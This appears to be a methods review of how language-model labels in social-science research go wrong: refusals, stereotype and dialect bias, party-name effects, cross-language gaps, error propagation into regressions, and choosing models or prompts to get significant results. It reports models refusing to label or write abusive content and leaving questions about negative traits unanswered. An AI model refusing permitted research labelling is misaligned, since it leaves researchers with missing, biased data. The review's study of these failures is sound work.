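The team that discarded posts blocked by a content filter was asking whether posts were "offensive", so the filter probably blocked a larger share of the offensive posts than of the others. If 200 of 1,000 comments are abusive, and the filter blocks 30 of these and 8 of the other 800, the researcher is left with 962 comments, of which 170 are abusive. Even if the model labels all 962 correctly, the researcher will report a rate of 17.7% instead of 20%. The error will be larger where the abuse is more severe, so a comparison between two websites could understate the difference between them.

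Another team repeated the request until the model gave a number. This fills in the missing values but doesn't solve the problem. The researcher keeps only the attempts in which the model happened to answer, and the final dataset doesn't show which labels took repeated requests.

Refusals do not always cause bias. Desai and colleagues mention one paper whose analysis suggested that refused texts contained no clear signal, and another whose results stayed the same without them. But only 10 of the 27 papers explained how unusable answers were handled. Researchers can record refusals as a separate category and count them for each group they compare. They can also calculate the range within which the true rate must lie. In the example, that is from 17.0%, if none of the 38 blocked comments is abusive, to 20.8%, if all of them are. People could then label those 38 by hand.

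### Rebuilding the text from its label

Human checking is slow, and people also make mistakes. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, proposes a test that needs no human labels. Suppose a model labels a news item "negative". The researcher asks a model to write many new items with negative sentiment on the same subject, in a similar style and length. Software represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and measures how similar the new items are to the original. If they are not similar enough, the label fails. To set the threshold, the researcher runs the same comparison on texts that the model itself wrote for that label.

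Two conditions must hold first. The model must recover the intended label for at least 90% of the texts it has written, and texts written for different labels must differ clearly in meaning.

The method is good at exposing vague categories. Hansen asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet to label an extract from a bank's annual report as clear or vague. Given no definition of clarity, the model recovered its own labels only 65% of the time. On a five-point sentiment scale, it recovered "mostly negative" in only 5% to 7% of cases for two passages. Before hiring coders, a researcher could use such results to learn that a scale has too many points or a concept needs a definition.

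Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a label is right. Hansen applied the test to sentences from financial news that several people had already labelled. In a sample where the human raters had agreed unanimously on every sentence, it passed 64 of the 77 model labels that matched the raters and 5 of the 7 that contradicted them. In a second sample, where the raters had been divided, it passed 40 of 53 matching labels and 16 of 29 others. Across both samples, the test carried some information, passing 80% of the labels that matched the raters and 58% of those that did not.

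Hansen suggests that the model is sometimes right in these cases. For example, the raters labelled a sentence reporting restructuring costs of about €30 million as neutral, while the model labelled it negative, and an investor might well agree with the model. But the test can't show whether the model is right, because it compares the model's labels only with the model's own writing.

Hansen discusses this circularity and concludes that an error would go undetected only if the labelling and the writing were wrong in ways that exactly cancel out, which seems unlikely. This is a fair argument about mixing up positive and negative, but it is less convincing when the model measures a different concept. A model that treats "abusive" as "containing swear words" will write comments full of swear words and label them abusive. Those comments will resemble the sweary comment it started with, so no step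 will reveal the error. Hansen points out that a language model uses the same network to label and to write, which makes such matching errors likely.

The test may also be impossible to run for abuse because, as Hansen notes, a model might correctly recognise hate speech and still refuse to write any.

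## Systematic errors in the labelling of texts

Labelling errors unrelated to anything the researcher is studying usually obscure real findings without creating false ones. Errors that depend on who wrote the text, whom it mentions or which language it is in are more dangerous. If a model labels harmless posts abusive more often when one group wrote them, that group will look more abusive in the results than it is. Error whose rate differs between the groups or periods being compared is called differential error, and it can produce a difference where none exists.

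Researchers can look for these errors by changing one feature of a text that should not affect the label, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the label changes. They do not need to know the correct label for this test.

### Names and dialect

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 211 short self-introductions in which only the first name changed. In one, the speaker enjoys quiet moments at home and likes routine. The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was intelligent, lazy or hireable, and produced more than four million labels.

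Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with typically Black names as more aggressive than people with typically white names, but the gap averaged 1.2 percentage points and was statistically significant in only one model. The largest gaps were also modest. On average, the models rated people with Arab names 7.6 points higher on "hireable", people with Black names 6.0 points lower on "self-disciplined", and people with Asian names 4.3 points higher on "intelligent" and 3.6 points lower on "confident". Törnberg tested each combination of model, question and minority group, and 116 of the 2,964 tests (4%) showed a significant gap after correction for the number of tests.

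A count like 18 of 19 shows the direction of an effect but not its size. It also does not amount to 19 independent tests, because companies train their models on much of the same text. The design gives names unusual influence. The introductions contain almost no evidence about the traits, and the prompt required a yes or a no, so a model had little except the name to base its answer on. Some of the names are also odd choices, such as Arlene, Shari and Rajesh on the Arab list.

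Dialect had far larger effects. In a second experiment, Törnberg wrote the same 15 introductions and 20 messages in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The table shows the change in the share of "yes" labels, averaged over the 19 models.

| Question about the text or its author | Black name instead of white name | African American instead of standard English |
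|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.9 points | −77.4 points |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |

Some of these gaps may not be errors, because many people use "professional tone" to mean formal standard English, and under that definition the labels describe the wording correctly. The gaps on intelligence (−17.9 points), anger (+15.3) and toxicity (+9.1) are much harder to defend. The anger and toxicity figures come from only 20 pairs of messages, all confrontational or frustrated, so those gaps may differ in size in ordinary posts.

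Törnberg did not have human raters label the same texts. Earlier classifiers trained on human labels also flagged this dialect as toxic too often, so the error did not begin with language models. A comparison with human labels could therefore miss it if the coders make the same error. Researchers with dialect in their data would learn more by rewriting a sample of their own texts and labelling both versions. Changing the model helps only partly, because all 19 models rated the dialect version lower on professional tone, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 98.8 points.

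### Training for acceptable behaviour

The hireability row of the table shows a penalty for dialect but a preference for minority names. All 19 models favoured Black and Arab names over white ones, whereas employers in field experiments call back fewer applicants with minority names. Törnberg suggests that this comes from the extra training companies give chat models to make them helpful and inoffensive. Discrimination by name is well known and easy to test for, so companies may have trained against it, while the penalty for dialect is harder to spot. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it without comparing the same model before and after the extra training.

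Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, looked for similar effects in ordinary labelling. A model trained to be inoffensive might avoid calling a tweet hateful, flag too many tweets as if to seem vigilant, or drift towards neutral labels on divisive subjects. Kotte ran three open models (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on six sets of tweets that people had already labelled. Each model has about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), which is small by current standards.

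In one set of 280 tweets, 67.5% opposed abortion. Zephyr labelled only 27.9% as opposed, and the other two models each labelled 43.9% that way. All three wrongly labelled some tweets as taking no stance. On offensive language, Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the others. On hate speech, Mistral made the opposite mistake and flagged 60.4% of the tweets that were not hateful.

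Zephyr labelled 43.0% of the tweets as hateful, the same share as the human coders. Kotte's error rates give the following counts for the 500 tweets.

| | Hate speech according to people | Not hate speech | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr labels it hate speech | 147 | 68 | 215 |
| Zephyr labels it harmless | 68 | 217 | 285 |
| Total | 215 | 285 | 500 |

The model missed 68 hateful tweets and flagged 68 harmless ones, so its overall rate of hateful tweets was correct even though 27% of its labels were wrong. A researcher who checked only that rate would have missed the errors. If the missed tweets came mostly from one year and the false alarms from another, the estimated trend over time would be wrong.

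Kotte recommends hand-labelling 50 to 100 texts before starting and calculating both error rates. This would catch the worst cases. But with 100 tweets, about 43 of them hateful, the estimate of Zephyr's sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 14 points, which is too wide to detect a moderate difference between two groups.

Rewording the prompt did not solve the problem. Kotte tried four prompts: a plain one, one that stressed safety and fairness, one that described the model as a "deterministic text-classification function", and one that allowed brief reasoning before the answer. On abortion, reasoning raised Mistral's estimate of opposition from 43.9% to 53.9% but lowered Qwen's from 43.9% to 40.7%. The safety prompt lowered Mistral's estimate to 37.1%. No combination of model and prompt came within 13 points of the human figure.

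Kotte does not attribute all of this to the extra training, since the three models also differ in their original training data. Some of Mistral's false alarms may also come from the prompts, which did not define "hate speech".

Kotte did not test larger models, and the evidence on them is indirect. The preference for minority names in Törnberg's experiment appeared in every large commercial model. Three Gemini models also left 20% to 25% of the dialect questions unanswered, mostly by refusing questions about negative traits, so training of this kind can also produce missing labels. But *Measuring Negative Campaigning across Languages with Large Language Models* (Hartman and Törnberg, 2025) found that two versions of GPT-4o closely matched trained coders in deciding whether politicians' posts attacked an opponent. Models strongly reluctant to apply unpleasant labels should have done worse.

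### Errors that vary with the speaker

The experiments with altered texts show that a bias is possible. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, looked for bias in a real dataset. They used 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had labelled 789 of these, answer by answer. The comparison covered 19 codes, including religious aspirations, secular aspirations, low ambitions for the child's education, plans for marriage or migration, and whether the parents had the money or knowledge to carry out their plans.

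The three models were GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Llama 2. Each prompt defined the code, gave four worked examples and asked the model to explain its reading before it chose a label. Ashwin and colleagues also trained small, conventional classifiers on the sociologists' labels. The average F1 score was 0.54 for the classifiers, 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.30 for the Llama models. GPT-3.5 was right on 90.9% of labels and the classifiers on 96.9%, so GPT-3.5 made about three times as many mistakes.

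Most of the models' mistakes were false positives, which were much more common for some codes than for others. Secular aspirations appeared about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' labels but about three times as often in GPT-3.5's, so a reader relying on GPT-3.5's labels would have greatly underestimated how much these parents cared about religion.

Ashwin and colleagues then tested whether the mistakes were related to the speakers' refugee status, sex, education, income and other characteristics. They found a relationship in one of the 19 codes for the small classifiers and in many codes for the language models. For example, the sociologists' labels showed refugees expressing low ambition for their child's education more often than hosts did, a statistically significant difference, but GPT-3.5's labels gave an estimate in the opposite direction. GPT-3.5's labels also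 showed parents expressing low ambition significantly more often when the eldest child was a boy, a pattern that the sociologists' labels did not support.

The study cannot show whether the sociologists' own mistakes varied with the speaker, because it used their labels as the standard. This favoured the classifiers, which were trained on the same sociologists' labels and would have picked up the same biases. Translation may have added to the models' errors. Interviewers spoke to some people in Rohingya, the transcripts were in Bengali, and the models were given English machine translations. Any meaning lost in translation was probably lost more often for refugees.

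GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are several generations old. Ashwin and colleagues kept the same conclusion in the 2025 journal version, which adds the newer Llama 3 to its keywords. It remains an open question whether the best models of 2026 would still make mistakes that vary with refugee status, but anyone with the transcripts could easily test this.

### Party names and other political cues

A party's name can change how people rate a statement. In 2018 the political scientists Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer gave ten coders 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, with a randomly chosen party name or none. Coders rated the same statement more positively with the Greens' name and more negatively with the far-right Freedom Party's. The names of the two centrist parties made no difference.

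Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the experiment with two OpenAI models and two Llama models of 70 billion parameters. The models labelled every statement under every party name. The Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and the Freedom Party's raised the chance of a "negative" one by 17.2. The centre-left Social Democrats' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 6.7 points, and the centre-right People's Party's name shifted labels slightly towards "negative". The models therefore made the same error as the people, but for more parties.

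Vallejo Vera and Driggers also conclude that the effect is stronger in models. With comparable statistical methods, the Greens' name raised "positive" labels by 22 points among people and by 45.6 among models. These figures describe a typical statement, not the average over all 200, which is why 45.6 is so much larger than 13.9. The method also measures each effect against the random variation in the labels. Ten people's labels vary more than those of a model that gives nearly the same answer every time, which alone can make the model's effect look larger. The effect may well be stronger in models, but these figures don't establish that it is twice as strong.

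Whether the effect counts as an error depends on the codebook. A call for a "modern and objective immigration policy" may well mean something different from the Freedom Party than from the Greens, so the name is legitimate evidence if the labels are meant to capture the party's real position. If they are meant to capture only what the sentence says, the name should make no difference, and comparisons between parties based on the labels will partly reflect the model's existing associations with those parties. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders also varied with the name, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 for statements with the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 for those with the Freedom Party's.

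The name of a single politician can also change how a model labels a text. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) swapped politicians' names in otherwise identical sentences and asked for the sentiment towards the person named. Across 42 combinations of model and language, the labels changed with the name in every model. Replacing real names with plausible fictional ones before labelling reduced the problem. This is more dependable than asking the model to ignore the name, but it works only where the name is not needed to understand the text.

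The stated nationality of a source can also change a model's ratings. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an experiment by Germani and Spitale (2025) in which four AI systems rated how far they agreed with policy statements. Agreement fell when the prompt attributed the statement to "a person from China". In the most extreme example, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%, and the model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government. Rating agreement is a different task from labelling, but a model that rated the statement's plausibility or tone could show the same bias.

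People are sometimes more biased raters than models. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked both to judge whether online comments contained logical fallacies, and labels showing each comment's source swayed the people more. Source labels may influence raters less when they judge an argument than when they judge a vague statement about immigration.

A cue can also be part of the text. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) examined whether news articles that are more positive or negative about a topic also seem more left-wing or right-wing. On strongly partisan topics, human and model labels agreed about the direction of the relationship. On elections and campaigns, the human labels showed no significant relationship (an estimate of 0.016), but labels from GPT and Llama models given only instructions showed significant ones (0.034 and 0.056). The models had apparently used tone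 as a shortcut to ideology. Extra training on human labels reduced GPT's estimate to 0.009. The error occurred on the topic where the true relationship was weakest, and a study using the labels from the instruction-only models would have reported a relationship there that the human labels did not support.

### Performance across languages

Comparative research often applies the same labels to texts in a dozen languages, so a model that labels English texts well and other languages badly would produce false differences between countries. The evidence suggests that models do better than one might expect in European languages, but worse in languages with little text online.

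Hartman and Törnberg compared GPT-4o's labels for negative campaigning with those of native speakers in ten languages, including English, German, Croatian and Hungarian. They judged the match close enough to label 18 million tweets by members of parliament in 19 European countries. But in most of the ten languages only one person had labelled each post, and the original team had measured agreement between coders only on the British posts, so the reliability of the other coders is unknown, even where the model matched them well.

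*Right Domain, Wrong Code* (Li and Fang, 2026) reports a broader test, using 150,000 statements from election manifestos in 48 countries. Trained coders from the Manifesto Project, a long-running study of party programmes, had assigned each statement one of 56 policy codes. Three of four inexpensive models were slightly more accurate on statements in other languages than on those in English. The table shows the share of statements coded correctly by an older, cheaper model and a newer, stronger one from each of two model families.

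| Language of the manifesto | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 33.3% | 42.3% | 30.1% | 45.2% |
| French | 29.6% | 39.9% | 25.4% | 44.5% |
| Korean | 35.0% | 46.5% | 37.3% | 55.1% |
| Greek | 17.8% | 27.5% | 22.9% | 32.6% |

The stronger models did better in every language in the table, but Greek stayed far behind. The gap between English and Greek barely narrowed in the GPT family and grew in the Gemini family. The language may not be the cause, since the Greek statements come from 13 manifestos in one country, and their subjects, or the habits of the people who coded them, may be unusual.

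People also find this task hard, so accuracy of 30% to 50% is less poor than it looks. In an earlier test, trained coders matched the project's master coding on 47% of units in a British text and 60% in one from New Zealand. The project's data also contain 590 groups of identical sentences repeated within a manifesto, and coders had coded the sentences inconsistently in 161 of those groups.

Researchers can separate the effect of language from that of content by giving a model the same text in several languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) had models judge the same answers in different languages and treated each language as a separate rater. According to the review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), the average Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters,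 was only about 0.3. This may exaggerate the inconsistency, because all the answers were correct. A good model would give nearly all of them the same verdict, and a few stray labels would then lower kappa. The same review reports a study in which models agreed with people noticeably less in Bengali and Odia than in the other languages tested.

Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, translated 100 descriptions of emergencies into 29 languages and asked people and a model how urgent each one was. People's ratings were consistent across languages, but the model's label for the same emergency could range from "not urgent" to "critical" depending on the language. The model belonged to the Llama 3.2 family, with at most three billion parameters and official support for eight languages, so the result is a warning about small models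 but is little evidence about the best ones.

Translating texts into English before labelling them can help. *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026) labelled Luxembourgish news comments by their attitudes to language. GPT-5 was the best model in every language, and the best results came from English translations, which people had checked and corrected. The Rohingya interviews were machine-translated, and the models' errors varied with the speakers' characteristics.

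### An error that grows as models improve

Newer models are usually more accurate, but Li and Fang found one kind of error that did not shrink as average accuracy improved. The Manifesto Project has one code for statements that oppose economic growth and another for environmental protection. The most frequent mistake of all eight models was to put anti-growth statements under environmental protection. GPT-5.4-nano did this with 50.6% of them and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol with 60.8%. The rate rose from 45.5% to 64.2% between the two Gemini models and from 37.7% to 60.2% between the two Qwen models. It stayed level at about 40% in the Mistral family.

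The two subjects overlap, and a sentence about living within the planet's limits could reasonably go under either. But the project keeps the codes separate so researchers can compare parties across decades. Labels from any of these models would make a party that campaigns against growth look more like an ordinary green party, and the effect would be larger with three of the four stronger models. All eight models favour the same wrong code, so comparing their answers would not reveal the mistake.

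## How labelling errors become wrong findings

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 comments on a website are abusive. A model catches 90% of the abusive comments and wrongly flags 5% of the others, so it flags 180 abusive comments and 40 harmless ones. The researcher counts 220 and reports a rate of 22% instead of 20%. The general formula is:

measured rate = S × p + F × (1 − p)

Here p is the true rate, S is the model's sensitivity and F is its false-positive rate. The size of the error depends on how common abuse is. If 2% of comments were abusive, the same model would report 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, because almost all comments would be harmless and the model wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments. If 60% were abusive, it would report 56%.

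### Equal errors shrink a gap

Most studies compare groups or periods, so an error in the difference matters more than an error in the overall rate. If S and F are the same in both groups, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives:

measured gap = (S − F) × true gap

If a labeller flags a share S of abusive comments and a share F of harmless ones in both groups being compared, the measured gap between the groups is the true gap multiplied by S − F. With S at 90% and F at 5%, a true gap of ten percentage points appears as 8.5. The old keyword index of geopolitical risk, which missed about half of the relevant articles, would cut any gap by about half.

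Shrinkage can make a real difference too small to detect, but it can't create a difference or reverse one as long as the model flags true cases more often than non-cases.

### Unequal errors create a gap

Suppose the comments come from two equally abusive groups of users. The model wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments in group A and 15% in group B, perhaps because group B writes in a dialect that the model tends to label as angry.

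| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Abusive comments | 200 | 200 |
| Abusive comments flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 40 | 120 |
| Measured rate of abuse | 22% | 30% |

The researcher reports an eight-point gap that does not exist, even though 1,800 of the 2,000 labels are right (90% accuracy) and kappa is about 0.72.

More data makes this problem worse. An eight-point gap would not be statistically significant with 100 comments per group, but it would be about four standard errors from zero with 1,000 per group and about 13 with 10,000. Cheap labelling encourages researchers to use very large datasets, in which such a false gap looks almost certain to be real.

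Unequal errors can also hide a real gap between groups. If 30% of group A's comments and 20% of group B's were abusive, the model would label 30.5% and 30% as abusive.

When a researcher switches models halfway through a project, the periods before and after the switch become two groups with different error rates. Kotte warns that this could reverse a study's conclusion without any change to the analysis.

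### Labels as the outcome of a regression

Many studies run a regression instead of subtracting one rate from another. Let Y be the correct label (1 or 0), and let the labelling error e be the model's label minus Y. The error is +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a missed case and 0 for a correct label. The model's label equals Y + e, so a regression on an explanatory variable X gives:

slope from the model's labels = true slope + slope from regressing e on X

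The second slope is the bias. In the table, the average error is +2 points in group A and +10 points in group B, so regressing the error on group membership gives a slope of 8 points. The true slope is zero, so the study reports 8. Economists have known this formula since the 1990s, and *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) applies it to labels from language models. The formula also holds when the regression has several explanatory variables.

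A model's scoring errors can average zero and still make an estimated slope wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through a case in which a model's scores are slightly too high for half the sample and too low by the same amount for the other half. If the errors are four points in each direction, they cancel in the overall average, but the estimated difference between the halves is off by eight points.

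The formula also applies when the model's error rates are the same in both groups. If the true rates are 20% and 30%, the model with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate labels 22% and 30.5% of cases as positive. Its average errors are +2 and +0.5 points, so the slope of the error is −1.5 points and the true gap of ten points becomes 8.5. A model can only miss true cases and only falsely flag non-cases, so the error in a yes-or-no label always depends on the truth. With a numerical score, errors unrelated to anything in the study leave the slope correct on average and only make it less precise.

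### Labels as the explanatory variable

A researcher may instead want to know whether abusive comments attract more replies. The label is now the explanatory variable, and the researcher compares the average number of replies to flagged and unflagged comments. Labelling errors put some comments in the wrong group.

Suppose that an abusive comment gets ten more replies on average, and that 20% of comments are abusive. With the first model, 82% of flagged comments and 3% of unflagged ones are abusive, so the measured difference is about 7.9 replies. If only 2% of comments were abusive, 27% of flagged comments would be abusive, and the measured difference would fall to about 2.7 replies. If the same labels were used as an outcome, the measured gap would be 15% too small in both cases. Labels for a rare category that are adequate as an outcome can therefore badly understate a difference when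 used as an explanatory variable.

This calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to anything else that attracts replies. They often will be related. If the model wrongly flags heated political comments, and people reply to those anyway, the flagged comments will have more replies for reasons that have nothing to do with abuse. The formula in Ludwig and colleagues' paper has a part for each problem:

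measured effect = (slope of the truth on the label) × true effect + (slope of everything else on the label)

"Everything else" is the part of the outcome that the true label does not explain. The second part can be positive or negative and of any size, so the labels can make an effect appear where none exists.

### Prediction and training data

All of these are what Ludwig and colleagues call estimation problems, in which the label stands for a concept that the researcher could in principle measure by reading each text carefully. In a prediction problem, the researcher asks how well a text forecasts something recorded elsewhere, such as whether a bill became law or a share price rose. The researcher can check the forecasts against that record, but the record may have been in the model's training data. Such training-data leakage makes the model look better at forecasting than it is.

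The economists sampled 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016 and asked GPT-4o to predict from each description whether the bill would pass. It was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate, but it identified only about a fifth of the bills that passed. Because only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, answering "no" every time would have been right 92.6% and 94.0% of the time. Leakage is therefore not needed to explain GPT-4o's accuracy, although the economists attribute it to leakage.

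Their second test is better evidence of memorisation. They gave GPT-4o the first half of each bill description and asked it to complete the text. It reproduced 344 descriptions word for word. Bill descriptions are formulaic, so some of these may be good guesses, but hundreds of exact matches are hard to explain by guessing alone. When told to ignore everything after the date of the bill, the model still completed 330 exactly. In a similar test on 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, it completed 60 exactly, and 73 when told to ignore later information.

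Ludwig and colleagues also cite a study by Sarkar and Vafa (2024), who asked Llama 2 to predict companies' risks from earnings calls held between September and November 2019. More than a quarter of the answers mentioned Covid-19.

Researchers can avoid leakage by using documents that have never been public, or an open model whose weights were published before the documents were. If they only want to know how well the model predicts within one collection, they can also test it on a random sample of that collection, because a random draw cannot depend on what the model's developer used for training.

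Leakage may also distort labels in an estimation problem. When a model labels a 2019 headline as good or bad news, its training data may include what the share price did next. If this affects the label, the label will predict returns better than the headline itself could.

### How far the choice of model moves an estimate

Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label the 2019 headlines as positive, negative or neutral, with nine prompts for each model. They then regressed share returns on each set of labels. For returns one day later, the middle 90% of the coefficients on "positive" ran from −2.48 to 0.08, while the average return was 0.045. For returns ten days later, they ran from −1.58 to 1.19. The coefficients are hard to interpret individually, because the regression also combined the label with the model's rating of how important the news was. But every regression used the same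 headlines and returns, so the spread comes entirely from the models and prompts.

The economists' second test was more reassuring than their summary of it suggests. Four models labelled the policy topics of 10,000 bills, and the economists related five topics to three characteristics, such as whether the sponsor was a Democrat. The middle 90% of estimates included both positive and negative values in only one of the 15 combinations. The size of the estimates varied much more. For example, estimates of how much more likely Democrats' bills were to be about health ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The direction was probably so stable because a bill's description usually makes its topic explicit. Economists face the same uncertainty when they change the model that scores occupations for exposure to AI.

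The usual confidence intervals do not capture these errors, because they account for sampling variation but are calculated as if the labels were correct. In simulations on samples of 5,000 bills, the economists checked how often a 95% confidence interval from the model's labels contained the estimate from human labels. For GPT-4o, the median across regressions and prompts was 92%, but in the worst 5% of cases it was 64% or lower. For the smaller GPT-5-nano, the corresponding figures were 78% and 39%. A small random sample labelled by people can provide the missing information about labelling errors.

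Choosing the most accurate model does not solve the problem either. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the risk of a side effect, with a true coefficient of 1.0. Three imaginary raters labelled which patients had the side effect.

| Rater's mistakes | Accuracy | Estimated effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on a random 15% of labels | 85.0% | 0.62 |
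| Misses 25% of side effects among patients on the drug, 1% among the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% among patients on the drug, 30% among the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

In the simulation, the least accurate rater came closest to the truth. Yang and Wang chose the error rates to make this point, so the simulation cannot show how common such cases are. They also reanalysed two published studies with eight models each. One was a trial of a reading programme for young American pupils, in which human graders' scores had shown an effect of 0.44 on essay quality. The models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The estimate closest to the graders' came from a model whose scores had a correlation of 0.65 with theirs, although the best-correlated model reached 0.73.

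The other study found that Russian state television was more likely to mention Russian officials in connection with good economic news than with bad. Labels from two of the eight models gave the opposite result. The original labels came from crowd workers, so the reanalysis shows that the finding depends on the rater, but not which rater is right.

### How often the conclusion changes

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often replacing human labels with a model's changes a study's conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including tweets, news articles and party manifestos, and ran them through 18 models with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses a researcher might have, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than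 Labour ones. About half of the hypotheses compared groups recorded in the datasets, and the rest compared texts with and without a keyword.

For each hypothesis, the researchers ran one regression with the human labels and one with each set of model labels, then compared the results. The table shows the average error rates for three of the models and for labels assigned at random.

| Source of labels | Finds a difference where human labels show none | Misses a difference | Reverses a difference | Overall risk |
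|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the three error rates, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. The often-quoted 31% is therefore not the share of the 2,361 hypotheses that led to a wrong conclusion.

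As expected, random labels rarely produced a false difference between groups, because their errors are unrelated to the groups. The language models produced false differences about three times as often, which suggests that many of their errors varied between groups. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by 41% on average, and only 2.7% of its estimates were within 10% of the estimate from human labels.

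High accuracy tended to lower the risk of a wrong conclusion, but not reliably. On one task based on 489 essays, Baumann and colleagues found cases where the risk was 50% despite an F1 score of 0.93. It varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology. The risk was unrelated to how well human annotators had agreed with each other.

These figures probably overstate how often the models were wrong. "No difference" means that the human labels gave a p-value above 0.05, so if they give 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the result counts as a false discovery. The risk of a false discovery approached 70% near the threshold and remained substantial further away. Baumann and colleagues also treated the human labels as correct. They dropped texts on which annotators disagreed, but in many of the tasks only one person had labelled each text, so disagreement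 could not be detected. Some of the mismatches will be human errors or texts that allow either label, like those that divided the doctoral students in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. The 31% is therefore best understood as the chance that a conclusion changes when a good model replaces the original coders, which is still high because published studies report one conclusion.

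### Picking the result

P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions, intentional or not, that come from the choice of model, prompt or settings.

A researcher who wants a wrong finding can easily get one by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. These rates are high partly because there were 90 to 126 combinations to choose from for each hypothesis. With only the seven best models, a choice reviewers would accept, the first two rates were still 69.7% and 68.1%. A reader who sees only the chosen combination cannot tell that the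 researcher tried others.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, avoided the problem of imperfect human labels by using questions with known answers. They asked 20 models whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews was written by a person or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the share written by AI should be zero. They tried 11 set-ups, varying the instructions, the examples, the randomness settings and whether the model received the reviews singly or in batches of ten.

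Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when it was given them one at a time, but 11% to 13% when it was given them in batches. A researcher who wanted to show that AI was writing peer reviews could have reported the batch result, and batching is a normal way to save money. The five newest models in the study did better, and none of them labelled more than 2% of the reviews as AI-written in any set-up.

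A set-up that gives a false result on one model often does not give it on the next. Thomas and colleagues counted a result as false if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, and 17 of 23 such results disappeared on the next model. On a second task, where models judged which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories, 32 of 44 false results disappeared. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose that researchers publish their full plan in advance and run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, because nobody can have tuned a prompt for that model. During their study, the average wait for a new model was about two weeks.

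Thomas and colleagues set a low threshold for a false finding on the diary task. The correct share was 50%, and they counted 53% as a false finding, although with 100 pairs of diaries a result must reach 59% to be significant in a one-sided test. Many of the results that disappeared were therefore small fluctuations that a reviewer would have dismissed anyway. Waiting for the next model also won't correct errors that all models share, such as labelling statements against economic growth as environmental protection.

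## Correcting estimates with a small human-labelled sample

A researcher can correct an estimate without finding out which individual labels are wrong. People label a random sample of the texts, and the researcher calculates how far the model's average for that sample is from theirs, then subtracts the difference from its average for all the texts. Survey statisticians have long combined cheap and expensive measurements in this way, and economists were applying the idea to errors in earnings data by the early 1990s. Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, two versions now common for labels from AI models, both follow these steps.

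1. The model labels every text.
2. The researcher draws a random sample in which every text had a known chance of selection.
3. People label the sample under the codebook, without seeing the model's labels.
4. The researcher compares the two sets of labels on the sample and uses the difference to correct the estimate.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for an average, such as the share of texts in a category:

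θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x_j) − (1/n) Σ [f(x_i) − y_i]

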